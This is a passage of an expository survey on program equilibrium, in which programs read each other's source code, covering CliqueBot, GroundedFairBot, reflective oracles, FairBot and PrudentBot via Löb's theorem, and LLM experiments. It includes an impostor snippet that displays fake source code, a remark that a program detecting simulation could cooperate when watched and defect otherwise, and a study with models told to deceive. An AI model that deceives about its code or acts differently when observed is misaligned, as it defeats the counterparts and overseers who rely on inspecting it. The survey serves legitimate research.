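Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, which rules out some attractive payoffs. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with games like the following.

| Fight or relinquish | Player 2: fight | Player 2: relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
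| **Player 1: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players can't take turns winning 10 because they play only once. If each independently fights with probability p, each averages 2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p². The maximum is 3.125, when p is 5/8. If they could coordinate so that exactly one of them fights, with each equally likely to be the one who does, they would average 5.

The players can decide at random who fights and who relinquishes by tossing coins before they submit their programs. Each player tosses a fair coin and writes the result, as a 0 or a 1, into an otherwise identical program. When two such programs meet, player 1's program fights and player 2's relinquishes if the digits match, and they do the reverse if the digits differ. Each fights against any other program. Neither player can change the odds, because the other's toss is fair, and a player who submits something else gets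 at most 2. The programs can read each other's toss, but only after both players have committed to their programs.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can achieve any individually rational payoffs, including those that require correlated actions. They also apply the model beyond software, to "commitment devices" such as newspaper advertisements, contracts and lawyers. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore like submitting CliqueBot, except that nobody has to match a text character by character.

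### What the text adds to the probabilities

CliqueBot and DefectBot both defect with probability 1 against DefectBot. An opponent who knew only these probabilities couldn't tell the two programs apart, but one who read their source code could see that CliqueBot would have cooperated with a copy of itself.

A program's code specifies its response to every possible opponent, while its mixed strategy in a particular game is its response to just one of them. A player stays with CliqueBot because the other CliqueBot would defect if she switched programs, so the cooperative equilibrium depends on how the program responds to opponents it isn't facing.

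In these games, a machine responds to its opponent's entire description instead of to the action the opponent takes. Rubinstein contrasts this with an ordinary equilibrium, in which economists assume that a player knows how others behave, probably because she has seen them behave that way before.

Promises that respond to the other player's action can be impossible to keep together or can leave the outcome unsettled. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price $50 below whatever the other charges, which no pair of prices can satisfy. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma both promise to do whatever the other does, they could keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by having each device respond to the other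 device. A shop can promise to match the price *printed* in its rival's advertisement, because that price is fixed before either promise takes effect.

Using programs also limits the number of possible opponents. Suppose there were three types of player, and a type could be any rule assigning one of two actions to each type of opponent. There would be 2³ = 8 such rules but only three types. Adding types widens the gap, and Rubinstein notes that even an infinite set of types can't contain every possible response to itself. Finite programs avoid this problem because most of these rules can't be carried out by any program.

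A player can have a program's text without knowing what it implies. Howard remarks that players who know each other's algorithms can't necessarily forecast each other's strategies. Logical access means knowing what follows from a program's text, by running it or by proving something about it. CliqueBot has source-code access but doesn't need logical access, because it only compares two strings of characters and never works out what its opponent will do.

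### The players commit blind

The players choose which programs to submit without seeing each other's choices, even though the programs then read each other's source code. Player 1 chooses CliqueBot because she expects player 2 to choose it too, but she has no more evidence for this than a player in any other game with several equilibria. If she is wrong, she can't revise her program after seeing his.

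*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes four ways information can flow between two decisions: neither depends on the other, the first depends on the second, the second depends on the first, or each depends on the other in a loop. In a program game, the players decide independently, while their programs' decisions depend on each other in a loop.

This makes a program game different from one in which a leader commits herself and a follower sees the commitment before choosing. In Chicken, a driver wins by visibly committing to go straight before the other driver chooses. In a program game, both drivers may submit programs that always go straight, in which case they crash. Each program has the other's full text but doesn't use it, and the drivers can't see each other's programs before submitting their own.

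In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader gains nothing by committing to an action. If she commits to cooperating, the follower defects and she gets 0, and if she commits to defecting, she gets 1. She does better by committing to copy the follower's action. He then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. But this works only if he moves after learning her rule and she moves after seeing his action. Two CliqueBots also both cooperate, but neither has to go first.

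### What full access takes for granted

A program game makes three assumptions, any of which can fail: each program receives the other's complete source code, that code is what will run, and both players know all this.

Source code doesn't fully describe a program's behavior if the program also depends on private state, such as a separate file listing opponents to defect against. Howard solves this by counting stored data as part of the program, so a program that stores a new opponent becomes a different program. Private information causes a similar problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* observes that earlier work on program equilibrium had neglected it.

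Sometimes the choice of program gives private information away. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They can't talk, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without commitments, they can succeed at most two times in three. With commitments, each player chooses either a stubborn device, which stays at home, or a flexible one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at home, they always find it, because the choice of a stubborn device gives the other player's device information that the other player didn't have.

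The second assumption fails if a player displays one program and runs another. In the notation of Critch and colleagues, every agent carries a copy of its source code, which they assume to be valid. Without that assumption, a player could write

```
def impostor(o, s, r):
    return "defect"

impostor.source = clique_bot.source
```

The last line attaches CliqueBot's text to a program that always defects. A real CliqueBot reads the attached text, finds an exact match and cooperates. The real CliqueBot's owner gets 0 and the defecting program's owner gets 5.

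The cooperative equilibrium can withstand some risk of this. Suppose the swap succeeds with probability f, and otherwise the opponent reads the true text and defects. The cheater then averages 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f, which is more than 3 only if f is above one half. An inspection that catches at least half of all impostors would therefore be enough to sustain cooperation in this game.

In Tennenholtz's model, one computer both compares the files and runs them, so no one can swap a file in between. But he notes that this computer needn't have the authority to carry out the chosen strategies. If it only reports "cooperate" to a player, she can still defect and collect 5. In their shop example, Kalai and colleagues want a newspaper or legal body to check that the advertisements lead to definite prices, but someone must also make the shops charge those prices.

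Access may also be one-way. Suppose player 2's program can read player 1's, but player 1's can't read player 2's. Player 1's action can't depend on what player 2 submits, so player 2 does best to defect. Player 1 knows this, so she does best to defect too. Player 2 could submit a program that rewards player 1 for cooperating, but if she did cooperate, he would have done better by submitting DefectBot. Kalai and colleagues report an argument by Katz and Shapiro that a player can't really change an equilibrium by hiring an agent whose instructions nobody else observes, but Fershtman and Kalai later found that hiring such an agent can matter under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

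Cooperation can survive even when players may refuse to be read, provided that the refusal is visible. Kalai and colleagues let each player choose an action privately instead of committing. The opponent's device can detect that she has not committed, but not what she will do. A flexible lawyer is aggressive towards such a player, so she gains nothing by keeping her action secret.

The players may not know what access their programs have. In Chicken, driver 1 might submit a program that always goes straight, expecting driver 2's program to read it and swerve. If driver 2 hasn't been told that his program can read driver 1's, he may also submit one that always goes straight, and they crash. Even if he has been told, driver 1 may not know that. She might then submit a program that swerves to be safe, although his program would have swerved if hers had gone straight.

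## Working out what a program will do by running it

Programs that check their opponent's text for particular words are even easier to fool than CliqueBot. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Several entries checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

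Running the opponent's program avoids this mistake. Source code is a complete set of instructions, so a computer with the code and its inputs can follow them to find out which action the program will take. This can fail when the opponent's program also runs its opponent's program, because each simulation then starts another and the process may never finish.

### Two programs that run each other

Here are two programs for matching pennies. The expression run(o, MY_SOURCE) runs the opponent's program and gives it this program's own text to read.

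```
def matcher(o, s, r):
    return run(o, MY_SOURCE)

def mismatcher(o, s, r):
    if run(o, MY_SOURCE) == "heads":
        return "tails"
    else:
        return "heads"
```

Player 1 wins if the sides match and submits matcher. Player 2 wins if they differ and submits mismatcher. Either program would beat an opponent that always shows heads. When they meet each other, this happens:

1. Matcher runs mismatcher to see which side it will show.
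2. Before it can show a side, that copy of mismatcher has to run matcher.
3. Before it can show a side, that copy of matcher has to run mismatcher, and so on.

No copy ever returns a result, so neither program shows a side. The same problem can arise when the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that runs its opponent and copies the result would reward cooperation and punish defection, but two such programs playing each other would never halt.

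In matching pennies, two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly and pick the winning reply, whatever method of prediction they use. If the matcher shows heads, the mismatcher predicts heads and shows tails. But then the matcher predicts tails and shows tails, contradicting the assumption that it shows heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives this argument for players with unlimited computing power who know the exact state of the universe, so neither more information nor a faster computer would help. It quotes Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

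One of the two players can still succeed if it has enough extra time to compute. Suppose matcher must answer within a thousand steps and mismatcher within a million. Mismatcher can run matcher to the end and win every time, while matcher would run out of steps running mismatcher before mismatcher decided. If both have the same limit, neither has time to run the other to the end and then act on the result.

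### Limits that apply to every method

If a program hasn't halted after running for a million steps, it may halt at the next step or never. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. His proof resembles the argument about matching pennies. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to check whether the second program itself will halt, then loops forever if the result is yes and halts if it is no, so the result would be wrong in both cases.

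The same limit applies to questions about cooperation. No program can always determine from another program's text whether that program cooperates with CooperateBot. For any program q, we can write a new one that runs q, ignores the result, and then cooperates. The new program cooperates exactly when q halts, so a program that could always detect cooperation would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

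Cooper and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted programs to check whether an opponent's action depended on its private random numbers. No program can always determine this, so theirs check whether the opponent reads the numbers at all. A program that reads the numbers but ignores them fails the check, even though its action doesn't depend on them.

These theorems rule out a method that can predict every program, but many programs are easy to predict. DefectBot, for example, always defects. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so its programs always halt. But no program in such a language can correctly predict all the others, because someone could turn the predictor into a mismatcher.

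Philosophers were arguing about predictors and their opponents before anyone studied program games. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the discussion to Michael Scriven, who used a contest between a predictor and an avoider to argue that humans are innately unpredictable. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied with a proof that relies on the halting problem, though they didn't name it.

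Brand and Dowe study a game in which two players repeat matching pennies forever and see the result of every round. Each player chooses a deterministic program that always halts, and may choose it at random. A player's payoff is roughly the share of rounds they win in the long run. Brand and Dowe prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the avoider picks her program at random, with whatever probabilities she likes. Some finite list of programs has at least a 99% chance of including it. The predictor writes that list into his own program, which copies the first program on the list until it makes a mistake, then copies the second, and so on. If her program is on the list, he eventually reaches it or another that does equally well, and he wins every round from then on. So he can win at least 99% of rounds on average. But the avoider can use the same method against him, playing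 the opposite of each move she predicts, and they can't both win 99% of the rounds.

The predictor in this proof uses a list of candidate programs and a record of past rounds, without source-code access. The proof works because the programs are deterministic once the players have chosen them. If a program tossed a new fair coin in every round, any predictor would be right only about half the time.

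A player may also know her opponent's program and still have no program that is a best reply to it. John Nachbar and William Zame proved in 1996 that this can happen in many infinitely repeated games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, all programs that take a number as input are numbered. In round n, the player says yes or no, and both answers give her the same immediate payoff. Her opponent starts running program n on the number n and continues for a few steps in every later round. If the program ever returns the answer she gave in round n, he punishes her for the rest of the game.

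She could escape punishment by giving, in each round n, an answer that program n will not return. But no program can do this for her, even though her opponent's program is short and she can read all of it. Until he punishes her, her program's answers depend only on the round number, so some program on the list, say number 5,000, gives the same answers. In round 5,000 she therefore gives the answer that program 5,000 will return, and he punishes her sooner or later.

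This can't happen when the players choose once from a few actions, because a trivial program can carry out each action. The only difficulty then is finding out which action is best.

### Stopping the regress by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to let two programs run each other and still halt. With a small probability e, his program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on its own text and copies the result. With e = 0.05, it might look like this:

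```
def grounded_fair_bot(o, s, r):
    if r[0] < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return run(o, MY_SOURCE)
```

Here r[0] is a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a single bit, and each run gets new random numbers.

When two copies meet, player 1's copy has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs player 1's program, and so on. The chain has exactly k runs with probability 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ · 0.05, so its average length is

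1 · 0.05 + 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 + 3 · 0.95² · 0.05 + … = 1/0.05 = 20.

About half of all chains end within 14 runs, and fewer than one in a hundred lasts more than 100. A chain can only end with a program that cooperates without running the other player's program. The program that ran it copies this move, and so does each earlier program in the chain, so both players' programs always cooperate.

The table shows how GroundedFairBot does against several opponents. The coin-tosser cooperates half the time, whatever it reads.

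| Opponent | GroundedFairBot cooperates | GroundedFairBot's average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Coin-tosser | 52.5% | 2.21 | 2.34 |
| DefectBot | 5% | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| CliqueBot | 5% | 0.95 | 1.2 |

No program earns more than 3 against GroundedFairBot. If a program cooperates with probability q, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability c = e + (1 − e)q, and the other program averages

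3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c).

With the payoffs used here, the average payoff is highest at q = 1 as long as e is at most one third. If e is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six averages about 3.02, so two copies of GroundedFairBot are no longer an equilibrium. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a table in which the payoff for defecting alone is 4 instead of 5. He also notes that only one of the two programs needs a positive e.

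GroundedFairBot responds only to what the opponent's program does when it runs, so extra spaces and renamed variables make no difference. It also cooperates with some programs that decide by searching for proofs. But the calculation assumes that a program can't detect whether it is running in the actual game or in its opponent's simulation. A program that could detect this would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the game, and collect 5 every time.

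Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The last program in the chain acts like a player in the first round, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it runs, as if that were the opponent's previous move. He shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, if they respond only to the opponent's last move. As Filan points out, this excludes win-stay, lose-switch, in which a player repeats her own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if he defected.

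With a smaller e, the program cooperates with DefectBot less often, but the chain gets longer. At e = 0.01, it cooperates with DefectBot only 1% of the time, but two copies playing each other need 100 runs on average. Filan finds these repeated runs wasteful, since the outcome is obvious from the start. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random instead of carrying out every run.

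Filan and Oesterheld also discuss whether it matters that GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot when it could get 5 by defecting. Oesterheld isn't sure that it does. A sophisticated opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose out against the other program. Filan objects that some people simply write bad programs, and that it would be good to exploit those. Oesterheld agrees that in a real tournament one should mostly try to exploit them. The best response to CooperateBot therefore depends partly on who wrote it, which can't be determined from its two lines of code.

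### Three players and shared random numbers

In a three-player game, each program has two opponents to run. If GroundedFairBot ran both whenever it didn't cooperate immediately, each run could start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that such programs may never halt. If the chance of cooperating immediately, e, is 0.05, their formula gives about a 5.3% chance of halting, barely more than the 5% chance of stopping at the first step.

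One way to make sure the simulation ends is to decide its depth in advance, using a shared sequence of random numbers. Suppose the cutoff e is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so each program acts as if two rounds of a repeated game had already been played. To find out what happened in those rounds, it runs all the programs on shortened sequences. The sequence starting at 0.02 gives the first round, since a program that reads it acts without simulating anyone. The sequence starting at 0.31 gives the second. The process ends because every simulation uses a shorter sequence than the one that started it.

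The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, and for small values of e the average running time is infinite even though the programs always halt. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store the results instead of recomputing them, the average running time becomes finite.

If programs of this kind share random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit her to. In the game of fight or relinquish, for example, the players could average 5 each by using a shared random number to choose who fights.

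Simulation can sustain fewer outcomes if each program has only its own private random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and they get nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- A lone lawyer can't stop a defector, who still gets 14.

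With shared random numbers, the pirates can sustain cooperation. If one defects in the simulation, the other two both see it and hire lawyers, so the defector gets 9 instead of 10.

With private random numbers, the two may not see the same thing. Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and the others hire a lawyer if they see it defect. She can write it so that each of them sees a defection with a probability of at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what her program really does. Both hire lawyers 9/16 of the time, and she gets 9. The rest of the time she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, or 13 on average. Altogether she averages

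9/16 · 9 + 7/16 · 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no program in a broad class they call simulationist, which use the opponents' code only by running it, can sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers. Programs that compare texts can do so easily. Each pirate can submit a program that cooperates if all three texts are identical and otherwise hires a lawyer. A program that defects three times in four always has a different text, so both of the other programs are certain to notice it, whereas a few simulated runs can miss the difference.

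The difference between a program's behaviour and a sample of it also matters with two players. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and he either keeps everything or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. Player 2 can then submit a program that keeps everything with probability 1/4. It receives the money with probability 3/4 and keeps an average of $3 when it does, so he averages $2.25, more than the $2 he would get by always returning $4.

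Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with separate random numbers and sends the money only if player 2's program is fair both times. The same trick then earns him only 9/16 · $3, or about $1.69. If g is his chance of being greedy, he averages 2 − 6g² + 4g³ dollars, which is highest when g is zero, so two samples are enough to make fairness his best choice. Player 1's program can safely take both samples because his program doesn't need to run hers.

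Private random numbers are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The prisoner's dilemma in Oesterheld's 2022 paper is such a game, because cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation in these games can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by randomising independently, again provided that each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. They leave open exactly what simulation can sustain in other games.

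### Reflective oracles

GroundedFairBot avoids the regress by sometimes acting without a prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues instead let some predictions be random. They imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program could always answer. An oracle that solved the halting problem could predict ordinary programs, but in general it couldn't predict programs that consult the oracle themselves, so two players with oracles would face the same regress.

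A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question resolves the paradox of a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would never return 1. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability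 exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle which has the higher expected payoff. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then acts at random. In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make both players show each side half the time. Any other answers lead to the same kind of contradiction as Rowena's and Colin's conjectures.

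Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In Chicken, one oracle makes driver 1 go straight and driver 2 swerve, and another does the reverse. The agents' code is the same in both cases, so someone who read it without access to the oracle couldn't tell which driver would swerve.

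Agents that use the oracle defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they compare their own actions while treating the opponent's action as fixed. GroundedFairBot can sustain cooperation because its action depends on what the opponent's program does. Accurate predictions help the players cooperate only if they submit programs that reward cooperation.

A reflective oracle is a mathematical idealisation that nobody could build. For some finite sets of questions, however, a computer can find consistent answers by constructing a game and computing one of its Nash equilibria.

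### Language models as readers of code

People often predict what a program will do by reading it, without running it or proving anything about it. They can be wrong, but the halting problem doesn't rule out their being right most of the time. Two papers from 2025 test whether large language models can do the same.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To see whether the models relied on helpful names, the researchers also tested a "masked" version of the code, without comments or the original class names, and an "obfuscated" version, in which meaningless strings replaced all the names.

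| Correct predictions | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop for obfuscated code suggests the better models were following the logic and not just recognising names. Reasoning step by step, which is a little like running the program on paper, nearly doubled Mistral Small's score on the original code. Programs that use random numbers were significantly harder to predict than deterministic ones.

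The test is easier than a program game in one important way, because the opponent always cooperates and so there is no regress. It also shows how much accuracy is lost by reading a program instead of running it, because the researchers found the right answers by running each program against the cooperator. The models they tested are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each model wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each model could read the opponent's last one and see how earlier stages had gone. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

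The researchers used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking a coin of her own colour and loses two when her opponent takes a coin of that colour. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. The models instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't substantially outperform them.

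The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. But the models kept reacting to each other, since GPT-4o, used as a judge, found only 9.9% of the later programs unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models seem to have read each other's programs between stages and then written new ones that responded to the opponent's moves. This avoids the regress, because neither program has to predict the other while it runs. But each model was reading an old version of its opponent, which is less than source-code access.

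The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive models were each stable.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also use a language model to read agents' code. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and two networks can behave identically even though their numbers differ, for example because the same internal units are in a different order. This is CliqueBot's problem with the extra space on a much larger scale. Lin and colleagues therefore have agents act through ordinary code, which the model can read.

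In one method, o4-mini reads the opponent's program and writes a program to play against it. A computer tests the new program against the opponent's, and the model revises it using the scores and any error messages. Then the players swap roles. The finished programs don't read each other's code.

The researchers tested this on three games with three actions per player, in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the hardest game, each player gets 11 in the best outcome, but if one aims for it while the other picks the second action, both lose 30. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in all three games. They did less well on a task in which two agents must meet on a grid to collect food, where scores varied widely and average performance fell in the later steps.

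These results are weaker evidence about reading code than the prediction test. The model received both its programs' scores and the opponent's code, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Because the players shared every payoff, neither had any reason to write code to mislead the other.

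## Working out what a program will do by proof

CooperateBot's two lines of code can only return cooperation, so a reader can tell what it will do without running it. An agent that can turn this kind of reasoning into a formal proof learns what its opponent will do from the source code, without watching it act or exchanging messages with it. This is the purest form of logical access. Proof can succeed even where two programs that run each other would never halt.

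A formal proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check a proof, so it can search for one by going through all possible texts in alphabetical order and checking each. Critch and colleagues assume this simple method. The programs in this section mostly look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel numbering represents programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program returns and about which statements have proofs.

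### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it:

```
def fair_bot(o, s, r):
    if provable("o cooperates with fair_bot"):
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. If PA proves only true statements, as almost all mathematicians accept, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

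If FairBot actually searched for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, it would never stop, because no such proof exists and there are infinitely many candidates to check. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, therefore let FairBot consult an oracle that reports whether a proof exists. Versions with a limited search come later in this section.

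Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is harder to see. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Most people who think about it expect defection, since a proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that player 1's program proves that player 2's program proves that player 1's program proves something, and so on forever.

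### Löb's theorem

The notation □φ stands for the sentence "there is a PA proof of φ", and PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear in PA's own proofs, while PA ⊢ φ is a claim we make about PA from outside.

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ itself.

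This is surprising because it seems that PA should be able to prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true" for any φ. But if PA could prove this when φ is "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

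Let A be the statement that player 1's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that player 2's does. Barasz and colleagues give the following argument, whose first four steps can be carried out in PA.

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is what the two programs' code says.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
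4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ (A and B). This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Because there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each has the proof it needs and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

The argument avoids the endless regress by relying on Löb's theorem. The proof of that theorem uses a sentence Ψ, "if this sentence has a proof, then C", where C stands for "both FairBots cooperate". Ψ can refer to itself for roughly the same reason that CliqueBot can recognise its own text.

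1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). This is how we chose Ψ.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → C). If Ψ has a proof, so does the sentence it is equivalent to.
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □C). If an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ. If a proof exists, PA can check it and so prove that it exists.
5. □Ψ → □C, from steps 3 and 4.
6. □C → C, from the programs' code.
7. □Ψ → C, from steps 5 and 6.
8. Ψ, because step 7 is exactly what Ψ says.
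9. □Ψ, because steps 1 to 8 are a proof of Ψ.
10. C, from steps 7 and 9.

The proof uses the programs' code only once, in step 6, and otherwise relies on the self-reference in Ψ. It doesn't trace one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning to ever greater depths. Critch and colleagues concede that the proof may be unsatisfying, since Ψ has little obvious connection to the programs. They conjecture that there is a more illuminating proof, which would begin with the line "this proof is a proof of C".

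### What FairBot ignores

FairBot also cooperates with a FairBot written in another programming language, or with one that searches for proofs in a somewhat different formal system. CliqueBot would defect against either. Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they act alike against every opponent, and show that FairBot treats any two such programs identically. FairBot has the opponent's full text but uses only what PA can prove about the opponent's action.

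This makes FairBot cooperate with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, fixes this by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot meets the second condition, but CooperateBot does not.

| Payoff to the row player | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
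|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent would act towards a third program, because that is where FairBot and CooperateBot differ. CooperateBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, and so does FairBot if PrudentBot provably cooperates with it. A program that considers only what it can prove about the opponent's action towards itself therefore can't tell the two apart.

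The second condition also needs a stronger proof system than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, one must show that PA has no proof of this false statement, and PA can't show that about itself. PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues also wrote a computer program that works out the results of such matches, even though the searches involved are unlimited. For the programs here, the method amounts to filling in a table with a row for each program and a column for each level, starting at level 0. A statement counts as provable at a level if it holds at every lower level. Everything counts as provable at level 0, including falsehoods, because there are no lower levels. Each program's real action is the one its row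 eventually settles on.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

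In the first row, both FairBots cooperate at level 0, which makes their cooperation provable at level 1, and so they cooperate at every level. In the second row, DefectBot defects at level 0, so its cooperation no longer counts as provable at level 1. PA+1 works the same way but ignores level 0, which is why PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against CooperateBot. If PA+1 included level 0, PrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot there would prevent its defection against DefectBot from being provable at higher levels, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

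Oesterheld isn't sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a fault, but Barasz and colleagues think it is, and they warn against picturing CooperateBot as a trusting person. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital but didn't, so formally it has "cooperated" with her, but she has no reason to spread it in return.

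PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" doesn't claim that it is. The paper's TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against both PrudentBot and FairBot. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Searches that stop

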